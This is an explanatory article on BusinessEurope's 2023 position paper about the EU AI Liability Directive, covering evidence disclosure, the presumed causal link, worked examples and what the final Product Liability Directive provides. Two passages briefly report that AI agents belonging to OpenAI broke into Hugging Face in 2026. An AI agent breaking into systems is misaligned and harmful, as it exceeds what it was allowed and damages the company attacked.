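# BusinessEurope's opposition to the EU AI Liability Directive

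## What would the AI Liability Directive have changed?

The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to win compensation in court when somebody's fault led an artificial intelligence (AI) system to cause damage. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in September 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, before Parliament and Council had adopted it. Each member state would have had to write the directive's rules on proof into its own legislation. These rules covered which documents a claimant could obtain and which facts a court could presume. On 14 April 2023 BusinessEurope, a confederation of national business federations, published a position paper on this proposal and a companion proposal about defective products.

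### BusinessEurope and its position papers

Companies belong to BusinessEurope through their national federations, which include Italy's Confindustria and Germany's BDA, according to the Historical Archives of the European Union's *Social partners in Europe*. BusinessEurope's position paper, *Product Liability and AI Liability Directives* (2023), gives the number of member associations as 40, while its *What we do* gives the current figure as 42, from 36 countries. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, found in 2014 that the members together covered at least 3.8 million firms with more than 60 million workers.

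BusinessEurope is also a "social partner", one of the organisations that represent employers and workers in formal talks at EU level. The European Commission's *Social dialogue* explains that the Commission must consult the social partners in two stages before it proposes laws on matters such as working conditions or occupational health, and that the partners may negotiate their own agreement instead. This requirement does not cover compensation for damage caused by AI. The Commission based the AI Liability Directive on its powers over the internal market, so BusinessEurope's status gave it no special say, and it took part much as any other interest group would.

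Interest groups usually take part in EU lawmaking through position papers. After the Commission proposes a law, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each draft amendments and then have to agree on one text. A position paper has no legal force, but it can give the people drafting those amendments arguments and wording to use. BusinessEurope's paper goes through both proposals article by article and offers replacement text for several provisions. The European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), which governs the EU's register of lobbyists, lists position papers among the activities it covers and exempts the social partners only when they are taking part in social dialogue.

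### Fault, defects and opaque systems

Under fault-based liability, the claimant must prove that the defendant breached a duty of care, meaning a required standard of conduct, and that the breach caused the damage. Strict liability does not require proof of fault. Under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, for example, the claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage. The manufacturer is then liable however careful it was, unless one of a few defences applies.

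Suppose a delivery drone falls on a pedestrian. The pedestrian could win a fault-based claim against the operator by proving that the operator flew the drone in stronger wind than the instructions allowed, and that this made it fall. A strict liability claim against the manufacturer would depend on whether the drone was defective.

If an AI system steers the drone, the pedestrian must show that the operator's breach influenced what the system did, and that this caused the injury. The pedestrian may be able to prove the breach and the injury but have no way of showing that the software would have steered differently in calmer wind. The European Commission set out to close this gap. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) attributes the problem to the complexity, autonomy and opacity of AI systems (the "black box" effect), and warns that high up-front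 costs could deter victims from claiming. Finding the right defendant can also be hard, since many people are usually involved in designing, developing and running such a system.

### The package of September 2022

The Commission published the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 together with a proposal to replace the 1985 Product Liability Directive, and the two were meant to complement each other. According to Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, the main difference is that product liability claims are based on EU law and are brought against manufacturers and others in the supply chain, while the AI Liability Directive would have supported claims under national law, which could also be brought against professional users and even consumers.

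The product liability proposal treated software as a product, whether it came inside a device or on its own, so the maker of a defective AI system would be strictly liable. It also eased the burden of proof. A court could order the defendant to disclose evidence, and it could presume a defect if the defendant failed to comply, if the product broke mandatory safety requirements or if it had obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the court could under certain conditions presume the defect, the causal link or both. Only private individuals could claim, and only for certain harms, chiefly injury, property damage and loss of data, according to the Commission's questions and answers, reproduced in EUbusiness' *AI Liability Directive* (2022).

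The AI Act is a separate EU regulation that sets safety and transparency duties for AI systems. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and Parliament and Council were still negotiating it when BusinessEurope wrote its paper. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a set of listed categories that includes recruitment software. The Act is meant to prevent harm, and does not compensate people who are harmed. The draft at the time required companies to keep records on high-risk systems, but the Commission pointed out that it gave injured people no right to see them.

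The AI Liability Directive would have put those records and duties to use in court. It took over the AI Act's definitions and cited the Act's articles in square brackets, because their content and numbering could still change. A reader in 2023 could therefore follow how the directive would work without knowing exactly which systems would fall under its stricter half. Both the content and the numbering did change, and in July 2024, with the AI Act finished, the European Commission's staff circulated an updated version, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It corrected the references and replaced "user" with "deployer", the final Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system.

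### Scope, and what stayed with national law

Article 1 limited the directive to fault-based civil claims that do not arise from a contract. People and companies could have brought these claims, as could insurers that had paid a victim and taken over the claim, and organisations acting for a group of victims. The claims could have covered any kind of damage that national law compensates.

The directive would have left most of liability law unchanged. National law would still have defined fault and causation, set the standard of proof, decided which losses count and how to calculate them, divided liability among several wrongdoers and fixed the time limits for suing. Cristina Frattone thought the proposal worthwhile, but argues in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) that it left basic questions open, such as what counts as fault or as a foreseeable outcome in an accident involving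 AI.

Article 1(4) of the proposed directive would have let member states keep or adopt rules more favourable to claimants, an approach known as minimum harmonisation. A country could, for example, have reversed the burden of proof altogether or imposed strict liability on those who operate AI systems. A company selling the same system in all 27 member states could therefore have faced different liability rules in each, above a common minimum. The product liability proposal instead used full harmonisation, under which member states may not adopt rules that are more or less favourable to claimants.

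### Article 3: access to evidence

Article 3 would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about a specific high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. Courts could have ordered this from the system's provider (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market), anyone who had taken on the provider's duties, or the user. The power would not have covered systems outside the high-risk categories, because the AI Act does not require comparable records for them.

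A person could ask for a disclosure order before suing, but first had to request the evidence from the company and be refused. They then had to give the court enough facts and evidence to support the plausibility of a claim. Once a lawsuit was under way, the claimant had to make all proportionate attempts to get the material from the defendant before a court could order a third party to disclose it. In every case the court had to limit disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate, weigh the protection of trade secrets, and be able to protect confidential information during the proceedings.

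Under Article 3(5), if a defendant in a damages claim disobeyed a court order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court would have had to presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption by showing otherwise. Refusing the claimant's initial, private request would not have triggered it. BusinessEurope still feared "fishing expeditions" and wanted tighter limits.

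### Article 4: the presumed causal link

Article 4 dealt with the missing step in the drone case, the one from the defendant's breach to the system's output. A court would have presumed that link if three conditions were met:

- The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3(5). The fault had to consist in breaching a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
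- The circumstances made it reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output, or the system's failure to produce one.
- The claimant had proved that the output, or its absence, gave rise to the damage.

In the European Commission's example, a provider that fails to file a document with an authority breaks a rule but does not trigger the presumption, because the omission is not reasonably likely to have changed what the system did. Running a system outside the area for which it was designed would trigger the presumption if the damage occurred there. The article did not specify who had to establish that a breach was reasonably likely to have had this effect.

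For high-risk systems, Article 4 tied fault closely to the AI Act. A claimant suing a provider had to prove a breach of the requirements in one of five areas: the quality of training and testing data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and prompt correction of known problems. A claimant suing a user needed to prove only that the user had ignored the instructions, had failed to monitor or suspend the system as required, or had fed it data irrelevant to its purpose. The presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link without it, which gave companies a reason to keep good records and hand them over.

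With all other AI systems, the presumption would have applied only where the court considered it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. It would have applied to private individuals who used an AI system outside their work only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so.

Any defendant could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. The Commission insisted that none of this reversed the burden of proof, since the claimant still had to establish fault and damage, but BusinessEurope called it a de facto reversal.

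### A rejected job applicant

The Commission often used recruitment as an example when explaining the proposal. Digital Watch's *European Commission proposes directive on civil liability rules for AI* quotes the Commission's promise of easier compensation for someone "discriminated in a recruitment process involving AI technology". Suppose an employer buys software that scores applications and automatically rejects those below a threshold. A 56-year-old accountant with all the listed qualifications is rejected within minutes and suspects that the software marks down older people. She brings a fault-based claim against the company that made the software.

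| What is at issue | Without the directive | With the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the software's records | Depends on national procedure and other EU laws | A court can order disclosure if her claim is plausible and the company has refused her request |
| Breach of a duty of care | She proves it | She proves it, unless the company defies a disclosure order |
| Effect of the breach on her score | She proves it | The court presumes it if the circumstances make it reasonably likely |
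| Effect of the score on her application, and her loss | She proves both | She proves both |

Her first difficulty would be showing that her claim is plausible. Software can discriminate through data that look innocent. Grozdanovski, who studies evidence in this kind of case, gives the example of an admissions system that considers where applicants live and ends up rejecting people from racially mixed areas. The accountant cannot see how the software works. Her evidence is the speed of the rejection, her own qualifications and perhaps the experience of a few former colleagues of her age. A national court would decide whether that is enough, and Frattone warns that the plausibility test could overwhelm the claimants it was supposed to help.

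Say the court finds her claim plausible and orders the maker to disclose how it selected and checked its training data. The records show that almost all the successful candidates in the data were under 40, and that nobody checked the data for bias. She can now argue that the maker breached the AI Act's data requirements, that those requirements exist partly to prevent discrimination, and that the breach is reasonably likely to have lowered her score. If the court agrees, she does not have to explain how the model turned skewed data into her score. The maker can respond by rerunning her application with only her age changed and showing that the score stays the same. The court would also have presumed the breach if the maker had defied the disclosure order.

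She must still prove that the score caused her a loss. If 200 people applied for one post, she may have lost only a small chance of getting it, and national law decides whether she can be compensated for a lost chance.

She also has a possible route under EU equality law, which already requires an employer to disprove discrimination once an applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume it. But those facts are hard to get. The EU's data protection regulation and the final AI Act both provide a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, but Grozdanovski finds that neither guarantees automatic disclosure.

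Her case could also have fallen outside the directive if a recruiter had looked at the score before turning her down. Recital 15, in the preamble, excludes damage that follows from a human assessment where the AI system only provided information or advice, so the system's maker could have argued that a person made the decision. Frattone considers this exclusion a serious weakness because people often rely on a machine's recommendation without checking it. She thinks judges could have narrowed it by following the EU Court of Justice's ruling on credit scores in *Schufa Holding* and declining to treat decisions largely shaped by software as purely human assessments.

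## What did BusinessEurope ask for in April 2023?

BusinessEurope asked the EU to narrow the proposed AI Liability Directive rather than withdraw it, although it doubted that the directive was needed. It supported fault-based liability for AI in principle. It wanted the AI Act finished first, tighter limits on the disclosure of evidence, and a presumed causal link only for high-risk systems.

Ireland's enterprise department published the full 17-page paper as a consultation submission. Of its eight key messages, four concern only the Product Liability Directive, three concern both proposals and one concerns the AI Liability Directive alone. The detailed comments run to about ten pages on product liability and three on AI liability. BusinessEurope wanted the Product Liability Directive to exclude stand-alone software, compensate only material losses and apply strict liability to AI only where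 it was high-risk. It also criticised that proposal most harshly, calling the disclosure rules "entirely unacceptable".

### What BusinessEurope welcomed

BusinessEurope called the fault-based approach "a positive feature" and supported harmonisation so that a company running the same AI system across the single market would not face different liability in each country. It accepted that opaque systems can make it hard to assign liability. It welcomed the attempt to lighten the burden of proof for people and businesses using AI, provided that producers gained protection against arbitrary claims. But in its seventh key message, it argued that the evidence did not justify easing the burden.

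BusinessEurope also liked the exception in Article 4(4) for claimants who could prove the causal link without the presumption, and asked only for a definition of "reasonably accessible" evidence.

BusinessEurope also welcomed the staged approach in Article 5, which provided for a later review of the directive. It suggested a first review after three years, while the Commission had proposed one five years after the deadline for national legislation. The review would have considered strict liability combined with compulsory insurance, so an earlier review would have brought forward a debate about the kind of liability BusinessEurope least wanted for AI.

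### Definitions and national rules

BusinessEurope thought it irresponsible to legislate before the EU had agreed on definitions of AI and high-risk AI. A definition limited to machine learning would expose far fewer companies to liability than one that included other techniques.

It also wanted to narrow one of the directive's definitions. The Commission's text allowed claims arising from an AI system's failure to produce an output that it should have produced. BusinessEurope wanted this to cover only output that the system "was specifically designed to produce". If the maker of a hospital monitor carelessly left out an alert for a dangerous heart rhythm, the omission could support a claim under the Commission's wording, but probably not under BusinessEurope's, because nobody designed the monitor to give that alert.

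A larger demand was to delete Article 1(4), the minimum harmonisation clause, to match the full harmonisation proposed for product liability. Hacker, who wanted stronger rights for claimants, also favoured full harmonisation, through a single regulation. But deleting the article could have left some claimants worse off than before. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), a few member states already presume fault once the victim has proved the damage and the causal link. Full harmonisation might have stopped them from doing so in AI cases.

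To support the deletion, BusinessEurope cited two results from the European Commission's public consultation: 77% of consumer and NGO respondents supported full harmonisation, and 70% of business respondents opposed minimum harmonisation. Both percentages appear in the impact assessment, but the question was about harmonising strict liability for certain AI products and services, which the directive did not do.

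The 77% figure also refers to individual EU citizens (68 of 88), not consumer groups or NGOs. None of the seven consumer organisations supported full harmonisation of strict liability, and four supported minimum harmonisation. The 70% figure does refer to businesses (59 of 84), but businesses tended to dislike harmonised strict liability in either form, with 42% opposing full harmonisation and 30% supporting it. Neither the 77% nor the 70% figure shows respondents' views on Article 1(4).

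### Who could ask for evidence?

The directive defined a "potential claimant" as any person or company considering a claim. BusinessEurope feared that competitors would use this definition to obtain valuable information. It wanted disclosure limited to people who had already sued, or at least to those who could show a connection to the AI system or its developer.

Ibec (2023), BusinessEurope's Irish member, had made a similar suggestion in January, giving evidence that the person had bought or used the system as an example. That test would suit customers better than people like the pedestrian hit by the drone and the rejected accountant, who had neither bought nor used the systems that harmed them. BusinessEurope's looser wording might have covered both, but BusinessEurope did not explain what would count as a connection.

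Limiting disclosure to people who had already sued would have forced claimants to start a case before seeing the evidence. Hacker expects court fees to be much lower for a disclosure request than for a full lawsuit. He also thinks early disclosure can prevent weak lawsuits, because people who find too little evidence may decide not to sue.

Another problem with BusinessEurope's preferred limit was that it would have reserved disclosure for claimants who had already sued, while Article 3(1) expressly required only potential claimants to show that their claim was plausible. Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce, asked in *European Commission’s proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)* (2023) for the same test to apply once a lawsuit had begun.

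### Which evidence, and the right to refuse

BusinessEurope wanted "relevant evidence" to mean only the documentation, information and logs required by the AI Act or related product legislation. Hacker reads Article 3 as covering more than that, but expects litigation to focus on the AI Act's records for practical reasons. The narrower definition would matter when the best evidence was informal. Under it, the accountant could still have obtained the maker's records on its training data, but not an email in which an engineer warned that the data included hardly any older applicants.

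BusinessEurope also wanted companies to be able to refuse disclosure on reasonable grounds, both before and during a lawsuit, without a court holding the refusal against them. The directive already allowed this for private requests, which made it more favorable to defendants than EU equality law. As Hacker points out, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Meister* that a refusal to provide information can count as one factor in a discrimination case.

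A right to refuse during a lawsuit would have been a much bigger change. Before ordering disclosure, the court would already have weighed the company's trade secrets and other interests, and the company would have had a legal remedy against the order. If the company could then refuse without consequences, Article 3(5) would have lost most of its effect. BusinessEurope did not specify who would decide whether the grounds were reasonable. Many businesses shared its dislike of adverse inferences. In the consultation, 63% of businesses (54 of 86) opposed letting courts infer facts from a refusal to disclose information, according to the European Commission.

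### Were "fishing expeditions" a real risk?

BusinessEurope warned against importing fishing expeditions from the United States, where parties to a lawsuit can obtain evidence from each other through a process called discovery. A fishing expedition is a demand for a mass of documents in the hope of finding grounds to sue.

Article 3 guarded against this by requiring claimants to show that their claim was plausible and by limiting disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate. In the Commission's example, a claimant would receive only the parts of a data set needed to prove a breach of the AI Act. Courts could also limit who saw a document or attended a hearing.

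Hacker thinks the procedure differs significantly from American discovery, but he accepts that people could misuse it to obtain trade secrets or put pressure on financially weaker companies. He would keep the plausibility test for competitors and protect trade secrets from them especially strictly. Everybody else would only have to show that they had suffered damage and that an AI system was involved. This would address BusinessEurope's fear of competitors without making it harder for injured people to get evidence.

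BusinessEurope's objection is stronger for countries whose courts do not work this way. It noted that Belgium has no pre-trial disclosure and that in Germany a party normally has to produce only documents that support its own case. It asked for support for courts in such countries because they might lack the means to handle confidential evidence. Eurochambres went further, describing a disclosure phase before the lawsuit as unknown to the vast majority of national systems and questioning whether the EU's internal market powers allowed such a large change to civil procedure.

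The Commission responds in its proposal that disclosure and rebuttable presumptions already exist in national legal systems. That may be true of these tools in general, but it would not have helped a Belgian judge running a pre-trial disclosure procedure for the first time.

BusinessEurope also argued that Article 3 would make AI more expensive to use. Citing a study on the AI Act, it put compliance costs for high-risk systems at roughly 17% of total AI investment, and conformity assessments (checks that a system meets the Act's requirements) at another 13.5%. But companies would bear these costs with or without the AI Liability Directive. The figures do not include the cost Article 3 would have added, that of finding documents, protecting their confidential parts and handing them over. Hacker expects this added cost to be low for providers of high-risk systems, because the AI Act already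 makes them keep most of the records.

### "Guilty until proven innocent"

BusinessEurope claimed that both proposals would in practice treat companies as "guilty until proven innocent". This is a poor description of Article 4 of the AI Liability Directive, because the claimant normally still had to prove everything except the link between the fault and the AI system's output.

BusinessEurope was more justified in calling this a de facto reversal of the burden of proof, as long as the phrase refers only to that one link. Hacker, who supports the presumption, also calls it a reversal.

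BusinessEurope complained that the defendant would have to "prove a negative". How hard that is depends on the defendant. A developer can often retrain its model on better data, rerun the case and compare the results. A small company that bought the system may have no access to the model, and could find the system as hard to explain as the claimant does. BusinessEurope mentioned the risk to companies that use AI, but did not propose a separate rule for them.

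BusinessEurope proposed that a breach of the AI Act should trigger the presumption of causality only if the breach was relevant to the damage. The conditions in the Commission's text already largely ensured this. More usefully, BusinessEurope asked for the text to specify whether the claimant had to prove that the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output. Because the Commission's proposal did not specify this, Hacker thinks member states could have required courts to investigate the question themselves.

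BusinessEurope also redrafted Article 4(1). Its version appears to presume a causal link between the fault and the damage, instead of between the fault and the AI system's output. This would have changed little, though it looks more generous to claimants, because they would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

Ibec made the same change but also appears to have rewritten the third condition to make the claimant prove that the fault gave rise to the damage. A claimant who could prove that would not need the presumption.

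### Hacker's opposite criticism

Hacker calls the Commission's approach "half-hearted" because it leaves claimants with too much to prove. In his main example, a bank uses face recognition software trained on a set of images of which only a quarter showed women. The software wrongly identifies a customer, Ms Smith, as a robber. The bank automatically freezes her assets, she misses her payments and her landlord evicts her.

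Ms Smith would have to prove that the training data breached the AI Act before she could benefit from the presumption against the developer. She would probably need a disclosure order and an expensive expert to do so. With the presumption, she would not have to prove that better data would have led to a different match.

Her claim against the bank would be harder. The bank's fault was that it did not check the match, which it could only have done after the software produced it. The bank could therefore easily show that its fault had not influenced the output. BusinessEurope's redraft would not have solved this problem, because it kept the requirement that the fault had probably influenced the output.

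Hacker would go much further than the Commission. He proposes strict liability for high-risk systems that should not cause harm at all, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. For systems that inevitably disadvantage some people, such as credit scoring, he wants courts to presume fault or a defect as well as causation.

### Limiting the presumption to high-risk systems

BusinessEurope's most far-reaching demand was to apply the presumption only to high-risk systems. It cited a Commission estimate that these make up about 5–15% of all AI systems. Article 3 already covered only high-risk systems, so with this change the directive would have done almost nothing for people harmed by other systems.

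High-risk systems may well cause a disproportionate amount of serious harm for their number, but some systems outside the category can be dangerous too. Hacker points out that the draft AI Act at the time did not classify self-driving cars or emotion recognition as high-risk.

BusinessEurope considered the presumption inappropriate for other systems because the AI Act places very few obligations on them. But the presumption only applied after a breach of duty, so a company with few duties would have had fewer ways to trigger it. Those duties could also come from outside the AI Act, such as from traffic rules. For these systems, the court also first had to find that proving the causal link would be excessively difficult for the claimant.

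The demand also undermined BusinessEurope's position on product liability. It had argued that strict liability should cover only high-risk AI because the AI Liability Directive would ease the burden of proof for all AI systems. If the EU had accepted both demands, someone harmed by an AI system that was not high-risk could have relied only on existing national law, without the revised Product Liability Directive or the presumption.

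### Who pays for the lawsuits?

Third-party litigation funders pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of any compensation. BusinessEurope feared that the disclosure rules would encourage these funders to bundle consumer claims into mass lawsuits. It thought small companies were especially vulnerable, and said a 2018 evaluation had found that a third of small and medium-sized companies had no liability insurance.

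BusinessEurope wanted stronger safeguards in both directives. For product liability, it asked for at least those in Directive 2020/1828, an EU law on collective actions for consumers. These safeguards cover the organisations that bring claims and their funders. Article 6 of the proposed AI Liability Directive would already have applied them to consumer actions under Directive 2020/1828, by bringing the AI directive within that law's scope. They would not necessarily have applied to other group claims under national law, which the proposal also allowed. BusinessEurope did not comment on Article 6.

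Hacker, by contrast, wants to make funding easier to obtain, because many claimants could not otherwise afford AI experts. BusinessEurope asked for transparent and responsible funding rather than a ban, so the two positions are not completely opposed.

### Other business groups

Eurochambres paid more attention than BusinessEurope to companies as victims. Over 93% of the businesses Eurochambres represents are small or medium-sized, and it welcomed companies' right to claim under the AI Liability Directive, which they did not have under the product liability rules. BusinessEurope recognised that AI users include businesses, but nearly all its demands would have protected defendants.

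Businesses were also less united on disclosure than BusinessEurope's paper might suggest. In the consultation, 33% supported requiring defendants to disclose technical information and 31% opposed it, according to the European Commission. Only nine individual small and medium-sized companies responded, and they approved of the measures to ease the burden of proof.

Ibec's comments were much closer to BusinessEurope's. Ibec sent them 12 weeks earlier, and several passages are almost identical, including those on potential claimants and relevant evidence. BusinessEurope may have reused Ibec's text, or both may have worked from a common draft. Unlike BusinessEurope, Ibec wanted claimants to disclose evidence too, and to show that their claim was probable, not merely plausible.

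| Issue | BusinessEurope | Eurochambres | Ibec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Finish the AI Act first | Any assessment is provisional until the AI Act is settled | Pause the directive until the AI Act is closer to final |
| Disclosure before a lawsuit | None, or only for people with a connection to the system or developer | Only for people with a concrete and identifiable interest | Only for people with a connection to the system or developer |
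| Presumption for systems that are not high-risk | None | Only in exceptional circumstances | Stricter conditions in general |
| Collective claims | Stronger safeguards on funding and mass claims | Delete Article 6 as premature | General safeguards against frivolous lawsuits |

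## Was the directive premature, and did it duplicate the Product Liability Directive?

BusinessEurope argued that nobody had shown a need for the AI Liability Directive and that the AI Act should come first. Summaries of its paper often say that it called the directive premature and duplicative, though the paper doesn't use the word "premature". BusinessEurope did see an overlap with the Product Liability Directive, but it proposed narrowing the Product Liability Directive and keeping the AI Liability Directive. The lack of evidence proved less than BusinessEurope suggested, the AI Act's adoption in 2024 largely resolved its objection about timing, and the two directives overlapped only for some kinds of harm.

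### No court cases yet

BusinessEurope's argument about need has two premises and a conclusion:

- The EU should create new liability rules only once somebody has proved them necessary.
- The Commission's own impact assessment found no court cases in which the problem had arisen.
- The directive therefore answered a "theoretical concern", and the need for it remained unproven.

The Commission had found no cases, but it explained that the AI systems most likely to cause difficulty were mostly not on the market yet, partly because they still lacked approval. BusinessEurope quoted this explanation in a footnote. If hardly anyone was using these systems, the absence of lawsuits could not show that existing law would be adequate for them.

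Waiting for cases also has a drawback, because the EU legislates slowly. The Commission proposed the revised Product Liability Directive on the same day in 2022 as the AI Liability Directive, and it will apply only to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. On a similar timetable, a law proposed after the first failed lawsuits would have come too late for several years of victims. Acting early is also risky, since lawmakers may misjudge what will go wrong. Frattone, who defends the AI Liability Directive in Verfassungsblog, mentions critics who thought it lacked robust scientific and empirical foundations.

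A more basic problem is that people who cannot get evidence may never sue. Frattone expects the information gap between victims and companies to discourage lawsuits and lead to opaque settlements, which leave no judgment for the Commission to count. The rejected accountant's claim would be one of these missing cases if a lawyer told her she could not prove it.

BusinessEurope cited a 2018 evaluation of the 1985 Product Liability Directive. It said that 40% of cases failed because of problems with evidence, mainly in the pharmaceutical and medical sector, but that 60–70% of cases ended in amicable settlements where evidence was not an issue. It added that the burden of proof had been no obstacle in successful cases, about 60% of those in the study, but this is close to true by definition. The relevant cases are those that failed and those that nobody brought, and AI is probably more like a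 complex medical product than a simple household appliance.

The same evaluation gives another reason not to treat a lack of claims as evidence that people suffered no damage. In four out of five cases, according to BusinessEurope, people did not claim compensation because the damage fell below the 1985 directive's €500 threshold.

None of this proves that the AI Liability Directive was necessary, but disputes about opaque software had already reached the courts. Frattone cites a 2014 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a company's credit-scoring formula as a trade secret, and a 2020 ruling in which a court in The Hague found that a biased system for targeting fraud investigations violated the right to private life. In both cases, people struggled with the problem the Commission described, although neither was the kind of damages claim the directive covered.

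The concern is also less theoretical now than it was in 2023. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Finishing the AI Act first

BusinessEurope had a better argument about timing, because the directive relied on the AI Act, which was still unfinished. Hacker, who wanted stronger liability rules, also described the Act and the liability proposals as "inherently intertwined".

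BusinessEurope was less clear about how long the EU should wait. In its eighth key message, it asked for the AI Act to be finished before the EU "fully" implemented the directive, which might have happened anyway under the ordinary timetable. But in its detailed comments, it objected to legislating at all without settled definitions.

Even the stricter demand was met. The European Parliament suspended work on the directive until the EU had adopted the AI Act, and resumed after the Commission sent its updated version in July 2024, according to Parliament's summary of the file. From then on, uncertainty about the Act's definitions was no longer a reason to delay the directive.

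BusinessEurope had also wanted to give the market time to react, and this argument stayed relevant for longer. Authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), but Stanciuc notes that lawmakers have delayed a core part of it. The duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest. Before then, a claimant could hardly have proved that a provider had breached them, so Article 4 would have had little effect on such claims. But the EU could have dealt with this by setting a later start date for the directive.

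### Where the two directives overlapped

BusinessEurope's complaint about overlap was mainly a complaint about the Product Liability Directive. Its remedy was to keep only high-risk AI under strict liability.

BusinessEurope went further on systems that continue to learn after their release. The Commission wanted courts to consider this ability when deciding whether a product was defective, and BusinessEurope feared that regulators who did not understand AI would treat learning as a defect in itself. Although it supposedly wanted to scrap the AI Liability Directive, it wanted that directive to cover self-learning AI. Under the heading "Regulate AI under the AILD", it wrote that AI issues belonged strictly under the AI Act and the AI Liability Directive.

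The final text of the revised Product Liability Directive can be used to judge how much the two laws would have overlapped. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) still compensates only individuals, and only for injury, property damage and the loss of private data. According to its preamble, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability under the directive.

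| Harm | Revised Product Liability Directive | What the AI Liability Directive could have added |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer robot breaks someone's arm | Covers it | Help with a claim against a careless operator |
| A defective app wipes someone's private photos | Covers it, unless the owner can restore them at no cost | Little against the app's maker |
| An AI-controlled forklift wrecks a company's stock | Does not cover it | Help with proving causation, and perhaps disclosure |
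| Recruitment software rejects someone because of age | Does not cover it | Disclosure and help with proving causation |
| An AI system's bad advice costs someone their savings, with no injury or property damage | Does not cover it | Help with proving causation, if national law compensates such losses and a contract does not govern the claim |

National law therefore still governs claims over the company's stock, the job application and the savings. Some of that law comes from the EU, such as the rules against discrimination at work, but no EU law now gives claimants the general help with proof that the AI Liability Directive would have given.

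The charge of duplication has some merit in the cases of the robot and the photos. The final Product Liability Directive keeps the strict liability, disclosure and presumptions that the Commission proposed, and they apply to all products, not just high-risk AI. Parliament and Council also specified that a claimant does not have to explain an AI system's particular characteristics to show that proof would be excessively difficult. Someone with such a claim would seldom have needed the AI Liability Directive to sue the manufacturer.

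Frattone thinks the directive would still be useful where the manufacturer escapes liability because nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. But the manufacturer would rarely be at fault in such a case either. The directive would have been more useful against someone else, such as a cleaning company that ignored a robot's instructions.

Small differences in the facts can decide which law applies. The Product Liability Directive covers lost data only if the owner did not use them for work at all, but it covers a laptop unless the owner used it only for work. If a defective heater set fire to a freelance photographer's laptop, the photographer could claim for the laptop if it also held family photos, but not for the wedding pictures that a client had ordered.

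Financial losses are a growing example of the gap. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent, and points out that the revised Product Liability Directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand strictly liable for injuries but not for lost money. The AI Liability Directive would not have helped a bank's own customers if their claims arose from a contract.

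The revised directive also does not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, because a company cannot claim under it. A developer could have a further defence if it was still testing the agent and had neither placed it on the market nor put it into service. A company in Hugging Face's position could have claimed under the AI Liability Directive, but it could have obtained a disclosure order only if the agent counted as high-risk.

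### What BusinessEurope won and lost on product liability

BusinessEurope had opposed a broad revision of the Product Liability Directive since before the Commission proposed one. *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and artificial intelligence* (2022) described the 1985 directive as future-proof and said it should remain based on physical products. A month after the April 2023 position paper, BusinessEurope published a joint industry statement, *Proposed Product Liability Directive revision may undermine Europe’s competitiveness* (2023). Another industry text it published that October, *Product Liability Directive* (2023), called for a "major rethink".

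The final directive met some of its requests:

| What BusinessEurope wanted in April 2023 | What the final directive provides |
|---|---|
| No strict liability for stand-alone software or software as a service | Software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud |
| Strict liability for AI only where it is high-risk | Strict liability for defective AI systems of every kind |
| An exemption for open-source software in an article, not just in the preamble | Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software outside commercial activity |
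| Compensation for material losses only | Psychological damage counts if it is medically recognised, and victims can claim for pain and suffering where national law allows |
| Tight limits on claims for lost data | Lost data count, but not if the owner used them for work |
| At least two years to write the rules into national law | 24 months |

EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022) shows that the Commission had proposed 12 months, so the longer deadline was a clear success. The open-source exemption has limits. A manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product is liable if the software is defective, and software supplied in exchange for personal data usually counts as commercial.

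BusinessEurope did not get its way on psychological harm, but Parliament and Council partly answered its question about whether a therapist's bill would be enough to prove such harm. They explained in the preamble that the damage must be medically certified, affect the victim's general health and be serious enough that it could require treatment.

The disclosure rules were a mixed result for BusinessEurope. It wanted companies to hand over only documents "readily" at their disposal, but a court may also require a company to compile new ones from the evidence it holds. However, defendants gained a right to evidence from claimants, and the directive leaves pre-trial disclosure to national law. These outcomes do not show how much BusinessEurope influenced the text.

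When Parliament and Council reached a political deal on the revised Product Liability Directive on 14 December 2023, BusinessEurope's director general, Markus J. Beyrer, spoke of "serious concerns" and urged them to reconsider. In its statement, BusinessEurope objected to third-party litigation funding, a reversed burden of proof and a lack of safeguards on disclosure, but did not mention the AI Liability Directive. Parliament and Council went ahead, and the revised directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024).

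### National law at the December 2026 deadline

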